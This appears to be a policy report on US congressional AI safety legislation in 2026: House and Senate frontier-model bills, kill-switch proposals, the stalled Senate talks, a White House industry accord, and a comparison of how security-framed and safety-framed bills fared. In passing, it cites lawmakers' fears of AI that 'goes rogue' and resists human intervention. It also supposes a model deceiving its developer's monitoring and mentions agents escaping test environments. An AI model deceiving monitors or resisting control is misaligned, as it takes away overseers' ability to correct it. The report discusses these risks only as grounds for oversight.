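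Under the bill, CISA, an agency in the Department of Homeland Security, would decide which companies, models and incidents are covered. CISA could update the rules as the technology changes, but members would be voting on a shutdown power without knowing exactly when officials could use it. Political objections to CISA had already helped delay the long-term renewal of a law on sharing information about cyber threats, according to Roll Call, so giving the agency a large new role could lose the bill votes.

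A kill switch works best when a model runs only on its developer's computers. It can't recall weights that a company has published or a spy has stolen. The requirement is still worth having, because the middle of an attack is far too late for a company to discover that it can't stop its own system.

Lieu and Moran presented the bill mainly as a safety measure to keep AI under human control. Lieu warned that AI systems could "go rogue" and resist human intervention, and Moran said humans must remain able to control what they build. The bill nonetheless gives the power to a security department.

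The two bills introduced that day also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would block any other federal power to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, unless the law granting that power expressly mentioned the FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders. If Congress passed both without coordinating them, a company could challenge a Homeland Security shutdown order in court.

### The SAFE AI Act and other House proposals

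On November 19, the same day as Trahan's revision, Sara Jacobs, Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and Virginia Democrat Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, set civil penalties for violations, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office.

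The outline closely resembles the FRONTIER Act, but the outline's sponsors intended from the start to let states adopt stronger rules. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, praised the room it left "for Utah and other states". Her support shows that at least one Republican was willing to back federal duties on developers without asking for preemption in return.

Jacobs gave several reasons for the bill, including national security, public safety and critical infrastructure. Beyer said the three lawmakers were still seeking advice on the text and working with the committees that would handle it.

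Jacobs and Maloy had already introduced the ATOMIC Act, a bill on testing AI models for nuclear risks, in July. It was the House's narrowest bipartisan bill of the year on security testing. In March, Jacobs and Beyer had joined Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, to introduce a bill on how companies build, train and deploy large AI models (Sara Jacobs's office's *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026)). That bill focused on transparency rather than security testing.

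### Commerce or the security agencies

The sponsors disagreed about which part of the government should have the power to stop a model. According to Roll Call, Trahan told a Washington audience in September that the FRONTIER Act would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", rather than bury it inside the national security apparatus.

By contrast, the administration's June executive order had put the NSA in charge of voluntary tests of frontier models' hacking abilities, according to Bullock. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the order also gave CISA and the Defense Department tasks in protecting government systems.

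The case for security agencies is that only people with classified knowledge can recognize some dangers, such as a model that reveals nuclear secrets. The NSA also knows which hacking methods foreign governments already use, so it can better judge how much a model would add to them. Publishing detailed results would show attackers what to try.

Secrecy would prevent outside researchers from checking the agency's tests and make it hard for a company to dispute a ban based on evidence it wasn't allowed to see. The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It uses software flaws to spy on other countries, so it might prefer not to disclose a flaw that a model had found.

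The Commerce Department isn't inherently open, and in June it restricted Anthropic's models with very little process. Any openness would have to come from the bill, which requires it only in part. The Secretary would have to publish final emergency orders, with redactions, and notify Congress of every order within three days. But provisional orders could stay secret, and the public couldn't use freedom-of-information requests to get the verifiers' reports from the department.

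Commerce should probably make the decision after security agencies have run the classified tests. S. 5616 would have had eight agencies lend staff to its Commerce office for a similar reason. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to consult only the department's Under Secretary before issuing an order, but the sponsors could easily add the NSA and the Energy Department to that requirement.

### How far the House bills got

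None of these bills appears to have received a committee vote.

| Proposal | Furthest stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Introduced only |
| Trahan's November revision | Never introduced |
| Lieu-Moran kill switch bill | Introduced only |
| ATOMIC Act | Introduced only |
| SAFE AI Act | Never introduced |

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on Energy and Commerce, but IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that neither has a leadership role there. They could ask for a markup but not schedule one.

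The bill had some help from Democratic leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work in September as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI. But Speaker Mike Johnson, whose party controlled the floor, preferred to let AI companies regulate themselves. The Senate was holding separate talks on catastrophic risk. The House sponsors had until January 3 to get a vote.

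## The Senate's catastrophic-risk talks and the blocked Warner bill, autumn 2026

Three senators were drafting a bill on catastrophic AI risk: Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee; Majority Leader John Thune, who decided what reached the floor; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Unlike the sponsors of the House bills, Cruz and Thune could schedule votes on their own bill. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the bill the most likely vehicle for action that year. But by the end of September the talks had stalled, and Cruz had blocked a competing bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat.

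### A duty of care and a power to block releases

The three senators did not publish their draft. Reuters reported the draft's main terms in September, citing two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks, according to Stan. The senators were still negotiating, so some terms may have changed.

The draft would have placed a "duty of care" on developers of the most advanced models, including, according to Reuters, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. In ordinary law, a duty of care requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, such as those a driver must take to protect pedestrians. The companies would have had to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were also debating whether to let the Commerce Secretary ask companies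 for proof that they were taking reasonable steps.

The draft would have let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could have challenged that decision in federal court. It would also have overridden state AI laws.

A duty of care can adapt as technology changes. If someone finds a cheap new way to stop models from helping people make pathogens, a company that ignores it may no longer be acting reasonably, even if Congress hasn't amended the law. But companies can't be sure in advance which precautions are enough. Courts usually decide that in lawsuits over past accidents. Waiting for an accident would be a terrible way to learn which precautions prevent engineered pandemics, so officials would have to judge them beforehand.

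Cruz wrote on X that the three were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. As he described it, the draft was framed around security, though that label is provisional without a title or findings. It was also narrower than S. 5616, which covered chemical, radiological and cyber risks too. But Cruz may have been giving examples, since leaving out cyberattacks would have been strange in a month when hacking by AI agents dominated the debate.

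The talks were a considerable change for Cruz. In July 2024 he had tried to replace a bill for a voluntary testing institute with a ten-year moratorium on AI regulations. Two years later he was negotiating over giving the government the power to keep a commercial product off the market. The change was smaller for Thune and Klobuchar, who had sponsored S. 3312, the accountability bill with fines for organizations that use AI.

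### Who would test the models

The senators disagreed most about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said in a statement that any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

The draft's other parts depended on who tested the models. To block a model, officials would need evidence that it was dangerous. If the only evidence came from the developer, the Commerce Secretary would rarely have grounds to act, and a company that looked less hard for problems would have less to explain. Government testers would reduce that problem, but they would also give the Commerce Department much more influence over when companies could release their products.

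When Cruz objected to Warner's bill on September 29, he said it would give too much authority to a new board and the Commerce Department, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

A judge could review a ban either before or after it took effect. If the government could ban a model first, the model would stay off the market while the company sued. If the government had to persuade a judge first, the company might be able to release the model in the meantime, and for a model with open weights, the ruling could then come too late to matter. A court could issue a temporary order within days, but it would need some evidence, which again raises the question of who tests the models.

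Preemption was the other large obstacle. Cruz insisted that federal standards also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Twenty organizations sent the Senate a letter on September 16 asking instead for a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signers included Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies (ARI, 2026).

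The letter also asked for mandatory government safety standards and compulsory independent audits of models before companies deploy them, even internally. The reported draft would have satisfied the groups only in part, because a duty of care is binding but can leave each company to choose its own precautions.

Two years earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had joined OpenAI, Google and Meta in asking Congress for a voluntary testing institute. Both groups signed the 2026 letter, but no AI company did. The letter cited that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as reasons for its stronger demands. It called voluntary agreements progress but said they would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

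### From the canceled markup to the standstill

The Commerce Committee had scheduled a markup before the August recess. Cruz canceled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation, but said in September that the committee might still hold one.

On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. By the next day, Semafor was reporting a dispute over how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had already posted her concerns on X on September 9.

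Cantwell's objections mattered even though she was not one of the three negotiators. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so even if they all supported the bill, Thune would need seven other senators to end debate. Many Democrats were likely to follow Cantwell, who had chaired the committee until 2025. Klobuchar therefore had to bargain with two Republicans while keeping her own party's support.

On September 16, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a much smaller bill that would require AI systems to have a "kill switch" controlled by companies. The Lieu-Moran bill in the House went further by letting the Department of Homeland Security order companies to use their switches. Kennedy told Everett and Gold that he didn't know whether anyone would object to his bill. He thought a larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably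 in the lame duck session too. The Senate does not appear to have passed Kennedy's bill.

On the morning of September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar both ruled out committee action before the election. Cruz said they still lacked a bipartisan agreement and that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck". He called this frustrating.

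The approaching election left less time, but it doesn't fully explain the failure. The committee chair and the Senate leader were both writing the bill and could have made time for it, but they had no text that they and Klobuchar all supported.

### Warner's first bill and the NSA

Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had already tried a different approach. In July he introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act, S. 5061, which would have made the NSA responsible for examining models. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a developer would have had to register a frontier model and give the agency its weights and details of how it runs at least 21 days before putting it on the market. A developer that refused would have owed at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available.

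The minimum fine comes to $36.5 million a year, which a company with billions in revenue could easily afford. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill set its minimum ten times higher.

The July bill would not have let the NSA block a model. The agency's director would have shared guidance with the company, but a company that had handed over its model on time could have ignored all of it, which was the plan's weakness. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* accurately described the arrangement as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime.

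The July bill defined the models it covered by capability rather than by a compute threshold. It would have covered any model that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would have designed the tests for applying this standard and revised them periodically.

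This definition would have covered a small biological model that S. 5616 and the FRONTIER Act would miss. It would also have covered a model whose safeguards a user could easily remove. But developers might not have known whether the law applied to them until they had run the board's tests. Almost any capable model could be modified to do something dangerous, so the law's reach would have depended largely on the threshold the board set.

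In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators also asked the administration for answers about Executive Order 14409, which set up the White House's voluntary review of models before release. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, criticized unpredictable decisions and unclear standards for judging a model's security risk.

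### The September bill

On September 24, Warner and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced a second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls for developers. According to Roll Call, frontier developers would also have to:

- give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release
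- put safety plans in place
- report most safety and security incidents within 30 days, and those that imminently threaten national security within 72 hours

Forty-five days is half the review period in S. 5616 and 15 days longer than the voluntary review under Trump's order. Testers could find many problems in that time, but it may be too short for experiments like RAND's, in which people spent up to seven weeks planning a mock biological attack.

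The reporting deadlines in Warner's bill are looser than those in the FRONTIER Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report every critical safety incident. If a model deceived its developer's monitoring system but did no damage outside the company, Warner's bill would probably let the developer wait a month before telling anyone. By then, the developer might have trained its next model in the same way.

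Replacing the NSA with a Commerce Department board made the bill look less like an intelligence measure. Warner also changed his argument to put safety first. On the Senate floor, he said that if Congress didn't "get safety right", it might miss other problems, including national security. The bill still belongs with the mixed bills because it has "security" in its title and a special deadline for national security threats.

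### Cruz's objection

Warner told Virginia reporters on September 24 that he would seek unanimous consent for his bill that afternoon. "Probably won't happen, but I'm going to keep pushing," he said, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*. He made the request on September 29, and Cruz objected. The bill did not yet have a number.

Schatz had cosponsored Warner's bill, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, spoke for it on the floor. Roll Call described the bill as Democratic-backed, and no Republican appears to have sponsored it. But in a *Washington Post* op-ed published the same day, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, supported compulsory pre-release tests on national security grounds. His own bill, S. 2938, would assign the testing to the Energy Department.

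Besides his complaints about the board's powers and the state laws, Cruz described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China. He also said that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner" and that a strong bill needed both parties.

The complaint about haste is partly fair. Warner was asking the Senate to create a regulator with binding powers five days after introducing the bill, without a hearing, a markup or a recorded vote, so any senator with doubts about the text had good reason to object. But Cruz ran the committee that could have held the hearing and the markup, and he had canceled his own markup two months earlier. Warner had no realistic way to get the slower process that Cruz said he wanted.

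Cruz's objections to the board and to the lack of preemption explain his decision better than the China argument, which is harder to apply to this bill. American companies would lose some of their lead if a 45-day wait delayed every release, but a company could reduce the delay by giving the board access while it finished its own tests. Cruz was himself negotiating a power to block models altogether, which could delay a release for much longer.

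Warner surely knew that the request would fail. He made it to force a Republican to object in public five weeks before an election. Unanimous consent can work for less contentious bills. Belmore (2026) noted in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, had passed the Senate. The AI bill's status remained "introduced only".

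### The accord at the White House

While Warner's bill was being blocked in the Senate, Trump and several Cabinet members had lunch with technology executives, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Afterward, Trump and the executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Later reports call these commitments the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI.

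The text makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and lists steps for doing so. It adds that writing those steps into law "may make sense" over time. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended, praised the companies' plans for internal controls and for internal and external review, but did not commit to any legislation. When reporters asked Trump why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

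The accord gained deadlines in December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The auditors will therefore be in place a month before the standards exist. This gives them time to learn how the companies work, but it also means the companies will have chosen and hired them before anyone has settled what a good audit must cover. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that drops its auditor will be embarrassed but won't be fined.

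Schatz had argued in the Senate that same day against relying on such promises. He doubted that companies approaching the largest stock offerings in history would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was more sympathetic to the industry. He saw a role for rules that companies set for themselves, with some form of certification like the international standards for quality management.

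The accord did not cause the standstill in the Senate, at least not by itself. Semafor had reported the standstill before dawn on the day the accord was signed, and the disagreements about testing and preemption were older. Negotiators may have felt less need to hurry because they had heard that an agreement with the companies was coming, but there is no public evidence of this.

The signed commitments probably made waiting easier for Republican leaders, since Johnson could point to them when reporters asked what Congress would do. A senator who was unsure about a new regulator could reasonably want to see first whether outside audits worked.

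The executives don't seem to have thought the matter was closed. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, reported three days later that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress. The accord could even help supporters of a law in the longer run. Once a company has an auditor and a safety team, a legal duty to keep them adds little to its costs, and it may want its competitors to have the same duty.

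### Cantwell's framework and the new Congress

On October 7, Cantwell published her own framework, under which NIST would write enforceable standards with other agencies. Nobody could release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. The standards would address cyberattacks, CBRN threats, loss of human control, AI systems that improve themselves, and agents that escape from secure test environments, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Open models would have specialized standards.

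Cantwell's framework was much stricter than the Future of AI Innovation Act she had sponsored in 2024, under which companies could have declined to take part in any test. It was also stricter than S. 5616 in that it would prohibit releasing a model until the auditor approved it, whereas S. 5616 allowed release unless the government objected. This requirement is close to the license in the April 2024 framework by Romney and his colleagues, except that an auditor would do most of the judging.

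By the time Cantwell published it, senators, companies and the White House had proposed at least five answers to the question that had divided the negotiators.

| Proposal | Who would examine a frontier model | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | Yes |
| Warner's July bill | The NSA | Yes |
| Warner's September bill | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Yes |
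| Cantwell's framework | Independent auditors, using NIST standards | Yes |
| White House accord | Company safety teams and auditors the companies hire | No |
| Cruz-Klobuchar-Thune draft | Not agreed | Not agreed |

Democrats won both chambers by wide margins on November 3 and will take control in January 2027. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee again, so her framework is probably the best available guide to what the committee will take up. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Even without a new law, committees could use subpoenas to obtain test results and incident records that companies have not published.

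The newsletter Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local contests. But it noted that campaign groups favoring AI safety had done well while the industry's groups had done poorly, and it judged strong legislation much more likely than before.

Such a law would still need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Trump's signature. Democrats could not override a veto without the votes of many Republicans. Trump's position has been unclear. In early November, according to Reuters, he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

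The election also changed the incentives in the lame duck session. In December 2024, Republicans had little reason to pass a Democratic bill because they were about to take over the Senate. This time, Cruz has reason to compromise on testing, because he has only until early January to write a bill as chair and preemption will be harder to get from a Democratic Congress. Democrats, however, have reason to wait for a stronger bill, unless they fear that Trump would veto it. Schatz said before the election that Congress should use the session to work on AI, but as of December 5 the committee does not appear to have held the lame duck markup that Cruz had mentioned.

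### The fiscal 2027 defense and intelligence bills

The annual defense bill is the most likely way for any AI provision to become law before the Congress ends. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, H.R. 8800, while the Senate's version, S. 4784, had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. The two chambers were already reconciling their texts by October 6, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

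The main chip provision in the Senate bill is Jim Banks's AI OVERWATCH Act, part of his effort to write the Commerce Department's conditions on chip sales to China into law. By mid-October the act had only been reported by committee, while his GAIN AI Act had passed the full Senate the year before as part of the defense bill. If the new act mainly preserves the administration's own rules, it requires less than GAIN did, which may make it easier for the White House to accept.

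Two sections of the House bill deal with technology related to AI. Section 1706 would extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats until 2035. The law expires in December 2026, and the Chamber of Commerce called its renewal critical. The extension would help companies warn one another about attacks, including those by AI agents, but it wouldn't regulate AI models. Section 1728 would start a Pentagon pilot program on data centers in orbit.

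The Senate's fiscal 2027 intelligence bill, S. 4615, deals more directly with frontier AI. It contains the NSA's proposed threat-sharing pilot program and research test-bed. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported the bill in August. If Congress again includes the intelligence act in the defense act, both programs could become law without a separate vote.

None of these provisions would require a developer to test a model, report an incident or delay a release. Leaders could add the catastrophic-risk bill to the defense act during the final negotiations. Cruz, who chairs the committee with jurisdiction, would be well placed to help them do so, but he, Klobuchar and Thune would first have to agree on a text.

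## Did the security framing help? Comparing the bills

Between 2023 and late 2026, members of Congress filed 22 bills that can be used to compare security arguments with safety arguments. One of the newest, a bipartisan Senate bill, would direct the Secretary of Defense to set reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026). In the table, "stand-alone" means that the bill has not become part of a larger bill.

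| Bill | Framing | Who would have to comply | Vehicle | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (the "playbook") | Security | Agencies only | Fiscal 2026 NDAA | Enacted, weakened |
| AGI Steering Committee bill | Security | Agencies only | Fiscal 2026 NDAA | Enacted, revised |
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act | Security | Agencies only | Fiscal 2025 NDAA | Softer provision enacted |
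| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act | Security | Agencies only | Stand-alone | Passed the House |
| AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act | Security | Agencies only | Stand-alone | No floor vote |
| Markey-Budd public health strategy bill | Security | Agencies only | Stand-alone | No floor vote |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 | Security | Agencies only | Stand-alone | Introduced only |
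| GAIN AI Act | Security | Chipmakers | Fiscal 2026 NDAA | Passed the Senate, then dropped |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Security | Chipmakers | Fiscal 2027 NDAA | Reported by committee |
| Securing Gene Synthesis Act | Security | DNA makers | Stand-alone | No floor vote |
| Pentagon AI contractor bill | Security | Pentagon contractors | Stand-alone | Introduced only |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, S. 5616 | Security | Frontier developers | Stand-alone | Introduced only |
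| Warner's July bill, S. 5061 | Security | Frontier developers | Stand-alone | Introduced only |
| ATOMIC Act | Security | Large developers, perhaps voluntarily | Stand-alone | Introduced only |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 | Mixed | Frontier developers | Stand-alone | Introduced only |
| FRONTIER Act | Mixed | Frontier developers | Stand-alone | Introduced only |
| Warner's September bill | Mixed | Frontier developers | Stand-alone | Introduced only |
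| Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 4178 | Safety | Agencies only | Stand-alone | Reported by committee |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act, H.R. 9497 | Safety | Agencies only | Stand-alone | Reported by committee |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, S. 3312 | Safety | Organizations using AI | Stand-alone | Reported by committee |
| Lieu-Moran kill switch bill | Safety | Frontier developers | Stand-alone | Introduced only |
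| Kennedy kill switch bill | Safety | AI companies | Stand-alone | Introduced only |

Six other proposals were never filed as bills: the Hawley-Blumenthal licensing outline of 2023, the April 2024 framework, the Cruz-Klobuchar-Thune draft, Trahan's November revision, the SAFE AI Act and Cantwell's framework. All six would have bound developers. This count leaves out Blackburn's draft because it copies the testing program in S. 2938.

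Some of the labels are judgment calls. The nuclear launch bill requires human control of AI, which is a safety idea, but its purpose was to prevent nuclear war. H.R. 9363 has "security" in its title but otherwise closely resembles a bill in the safety group.

### How each kind of bill fared

The next table omits the ATOMIC Act because its sponsors' description leaves unclear whether a developer could refuse the tests. "Duties on business" covers duties on any company, including chipmakers and companies that only use AI.

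| Framing and burden | Bills | No floor vote | Passed one chamber | Enacted in some form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security, duties on business | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Security, agencies only | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Safety, duties on business | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety, agencies only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed, duties on business | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Only bills framed around security became law or passed a chamber. But the three that became law required nothing of companies, and all three passed as part of a defense act. Seven bills would clearly bind AI developers, and none appears to have received a committee vote. Two of the seven were framed around security, two around safety and three around both.

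The fact that all three enacted bills were security-framed proves little about whether the framing helped. Thirteen of the 21 bills were security-framed, so if chance alone had picked the three that became law, all three would have been security-framed about 22 percent of the time. All three would have been agency-only bills about 6 percent of the time, and all three would have come from the five bills with a defense act as their vehicle less than 1 percent of the time.

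A bill's legislative vehicle therefore fits the results best. However, the comparison is partly circular, since some bills have a vehicle in the table only because Congress enacted them that way. The calculation also treats the bills as independent, although many had the same sponsors, opponents and deadlines.

### The usual odds for a bill

About 300 of the 10,000 bills in a typical Congress become law, according to Casas, Denny and Wilkerson in LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. They also found that about half of all successful bills pass inside other bills, as "hitchhikers". If the 300 are the half that pass on their own, about 600 bills succeed in total, a baseline rate of 6 percent.

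Three of 21 is 14 percent, but that rate overstates how well the AI bills did. The 6 percent figure covers only complete bills that Congress inserted into others, and Congress rewrote or cut back all three AI bills. The tracking site GovTrack uses a looser rule, requiring about a third of a bill's provisions to appear in enacted laws, according to Free Government Information's *How a complex network of bills becomes a law*. The nuclear launch bill, which lost its funding ban and its main definition, might fail even that test. If only the steering committee bill counted, the AI rate would be about 5 percent.

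The choice of bills also raises the rate of enactment, because people are more likely to write about a bill that becomes law. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. Including provisions that began inside a defense act, such as the security rules for Pentagon contractors, would distort the rate further, because the public seldom hears about those that committee staff drafted and dropped.

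Congress also enacted few bills of any kind in these years. The 118th Congress enacted 274, and the 119th had enacted only 97 when the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Congress Passing Legislation At Historically Low Clip* compared the two before the 2026 midterms. Those totals leave out bills that became law as part of other bills.

Bills that get through committee have much better odds of becoming law. Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, followed the roughly 550 Senate bills that did so in each Congress from 2017 to 2023. Between 31 and 47 percent became law, either on their own or as part of other laws. At those rates, two such bills would both fail between 28 and 48 percent of the time, so it is not surprising that S. 4178 and S. 3312 both failed.

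The terrorism bill's fate so far is typical too. More than half of the bills that the House sent to the Senate in those years died there without a hearing. This one had a security argument and a unanimous committee vote behind it, but it hasn't yet had a Senate hearing either.

### Two pairs of similar bills

Comparing bills with similar provisions removes some of these problems. S. 5616 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would both bind frontier developers. The security playbook bill and the AI Safety Institute bill, S. 4178, would both assign work to an agency. The table lists other differences that could explain what happened to the bills.

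| | S. 5616 | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Security playbook | AI Safety Institute bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Security | Mixed | Security | Safety |
| Time available | 15 days | 14 months so far | 6 months until enactment | 8 months |
| Sponsors' position | Lead sponsor was retiring | None chaired the committee | Party leaders on relevant House panels | Lead sponsor chaired the committee |
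| Committee | Commerce | Commerce | Intelligence | Commerce |
| Cost to companies | High | High | None | None |
| White House | Changing hands | Opposed new rules | No known objection | Biden in favor, but about to leave |
| Furthest stage | Introduced only | Introduced only | Enacted, weakened | Reported by committee |

The two binding bills reached the same stage, but the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has had far more time to advance. Its failure is therefore stronger evidence of what the Senate would accept.

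Warner's July bill is a better match for it in some ways, since he introduced his in the same Congress and justified it on security grounds. His bill got no further, but it had less time, and Warner is in the minority party. In Volden and Wiseman's effectiveness scores for the Center for Effective Lawmaking, minority senators in the 118th Congress averaged 0.88, compared with 1.11 for the majority and 1.51 for committee chairs. The gap is much wider in the House, where the averages were 0.55, 1.44 and 2.47.

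The sponsors' seniority can't explain the difference between the two agency bills, because Cantwell chaired the committee that handled her institute bill and still couldn't get it to the floor. The burden on companies can't explain it either, since companies had publicly asked Congress to establish the institute.

The choice of committee is a more likely cause, since the Intelligence committees could put the playbook into their own annual bill. Party politics also worked against Cantwell in late 2024, whereas the playbook went through when one party controlled both Congress and the White House.

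Some of the playbook's advantage came from its subject, because a bill on foreign spying belongs with the Intelligence committees. Describing Cantwell's bill as a security measure would not have been enough to send it there.

The House has come close to testing whether the security framing helps. The Science Committee quickly approved H.R. 9497, on AI "reliability", but has not acted on H.R. 9363, a similar bill with "security" in its title. The new name clearly hasn't been enough, but the committee has also changed chairs, from Frank Lucas, who sponsored H.R. 9497, to Brian Babin. Babin argued in *Trump sees the China threat* (2026) that winning the AI race depended on smart policy, not government control. H.R. 9363 would impose very little government control, so his view may not be what is holding it up.

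In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal began to lead with cyberattacks when arguing for S. 2938. This was another test of the security framing, because the bill's text, sponsors and committee stayed the same. Republican leaders still scheduled no vote. But the midterms were seven weeks away, and Roll Call reported that Republican senators had not discussed AI rules in depth at their September 15 policy lunch, so they may never have given the new argument much thought.

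With so few cases, one different outcome would change the comparison. If negotiators had put the AI Safety Institute into the 2024 defense act, half of the agency-only safety bills would have become law, a slightly higher rate than for the security bills. The record provides better evidence against the claim that a security argument is enough to get binding rules through Congress. It can't rule out a modest benefit, such as an extra cosponsor or a somewhat better chance of a hearing.

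### Republican sponsors and the defense committees

Safety-framed bills attracted Republicans too, although supporters of the security framing expect it to appeal to a party that is often wary of regulation. All five safety-framed bills in the table had a Republican sponsor: Thune, Young, Obernolte, Nathaniel Moran and Kennedy. Moran and Kennedy were even willing to require companies to install a shutdown mechanism. S. 4178 had four Republican sponsors and S. 5616 had two, though the backers of S. 4178 had months longer to recruit them.

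Warner's September bill was partly about security but seems to have attracted no Republican sponsor. Security arguments weren't necessary to get a Republican sponsor for a bill, though they may have helped some Republicans explain their support to colleagues or voters.

There is better evidence that security bills benefit from the annual defense act. *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes* (Volden, Wiseman and colleagues) found that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own, with large differences between policy areas. In the 118th Congress, the defense act for fiscal 2024 carried more of these bills than any other measure.

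Seven bills sponsored by Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, became law on their own in that Congress, and Volden and Wiseman found that only one of them concerned national defense. Another twelve passed inside other laws, and nearly all of those were about the armed forces or national security. Cornyn was equally senior and well connected for both groups of bills, so a bill's subject seems to have affected whether it passed on its own or inside another law.

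The sponsor matters too, since a less practiced senator might have failed with the same idea. Mike Rounds, who proposed the Pentagon's AGI committee, sat on the Armed Services Committee. He also had five of his bills incorporated into laws sponsored by others, the third most of any senator in that Congress.

Binding bills have become law through ordinary committees when the right person took them up. LegBranch gives the example of Senator Abraham Ribicoff's bill to strengthen federal regulation of car safety, which had 12 cosponsors but stalled in the Commerce Committee. The committee's chair, Warren Magnuson, wanted a popular issue after a difficult reelection campaign, so he introduced a bill with much of the same language and got it enacted in 1966. The argument for regulation was about safety throughout.

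Going through the defense committees also limits what a bill can do. The October contractor bill would let the Pentagon question companies because it buys their products. A developer with no military contracts would presumably not have to report anything, even if its model were just as dangerous.

When a bill passes as part of a larger one, that doesn't prove its sponsor persuaded many people, either. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson suggest that members judge such bills more on their merits because few people notice them. Most members who voted for the 2025 defense act probably had no opinion about the NSA's guidance on AI theft.

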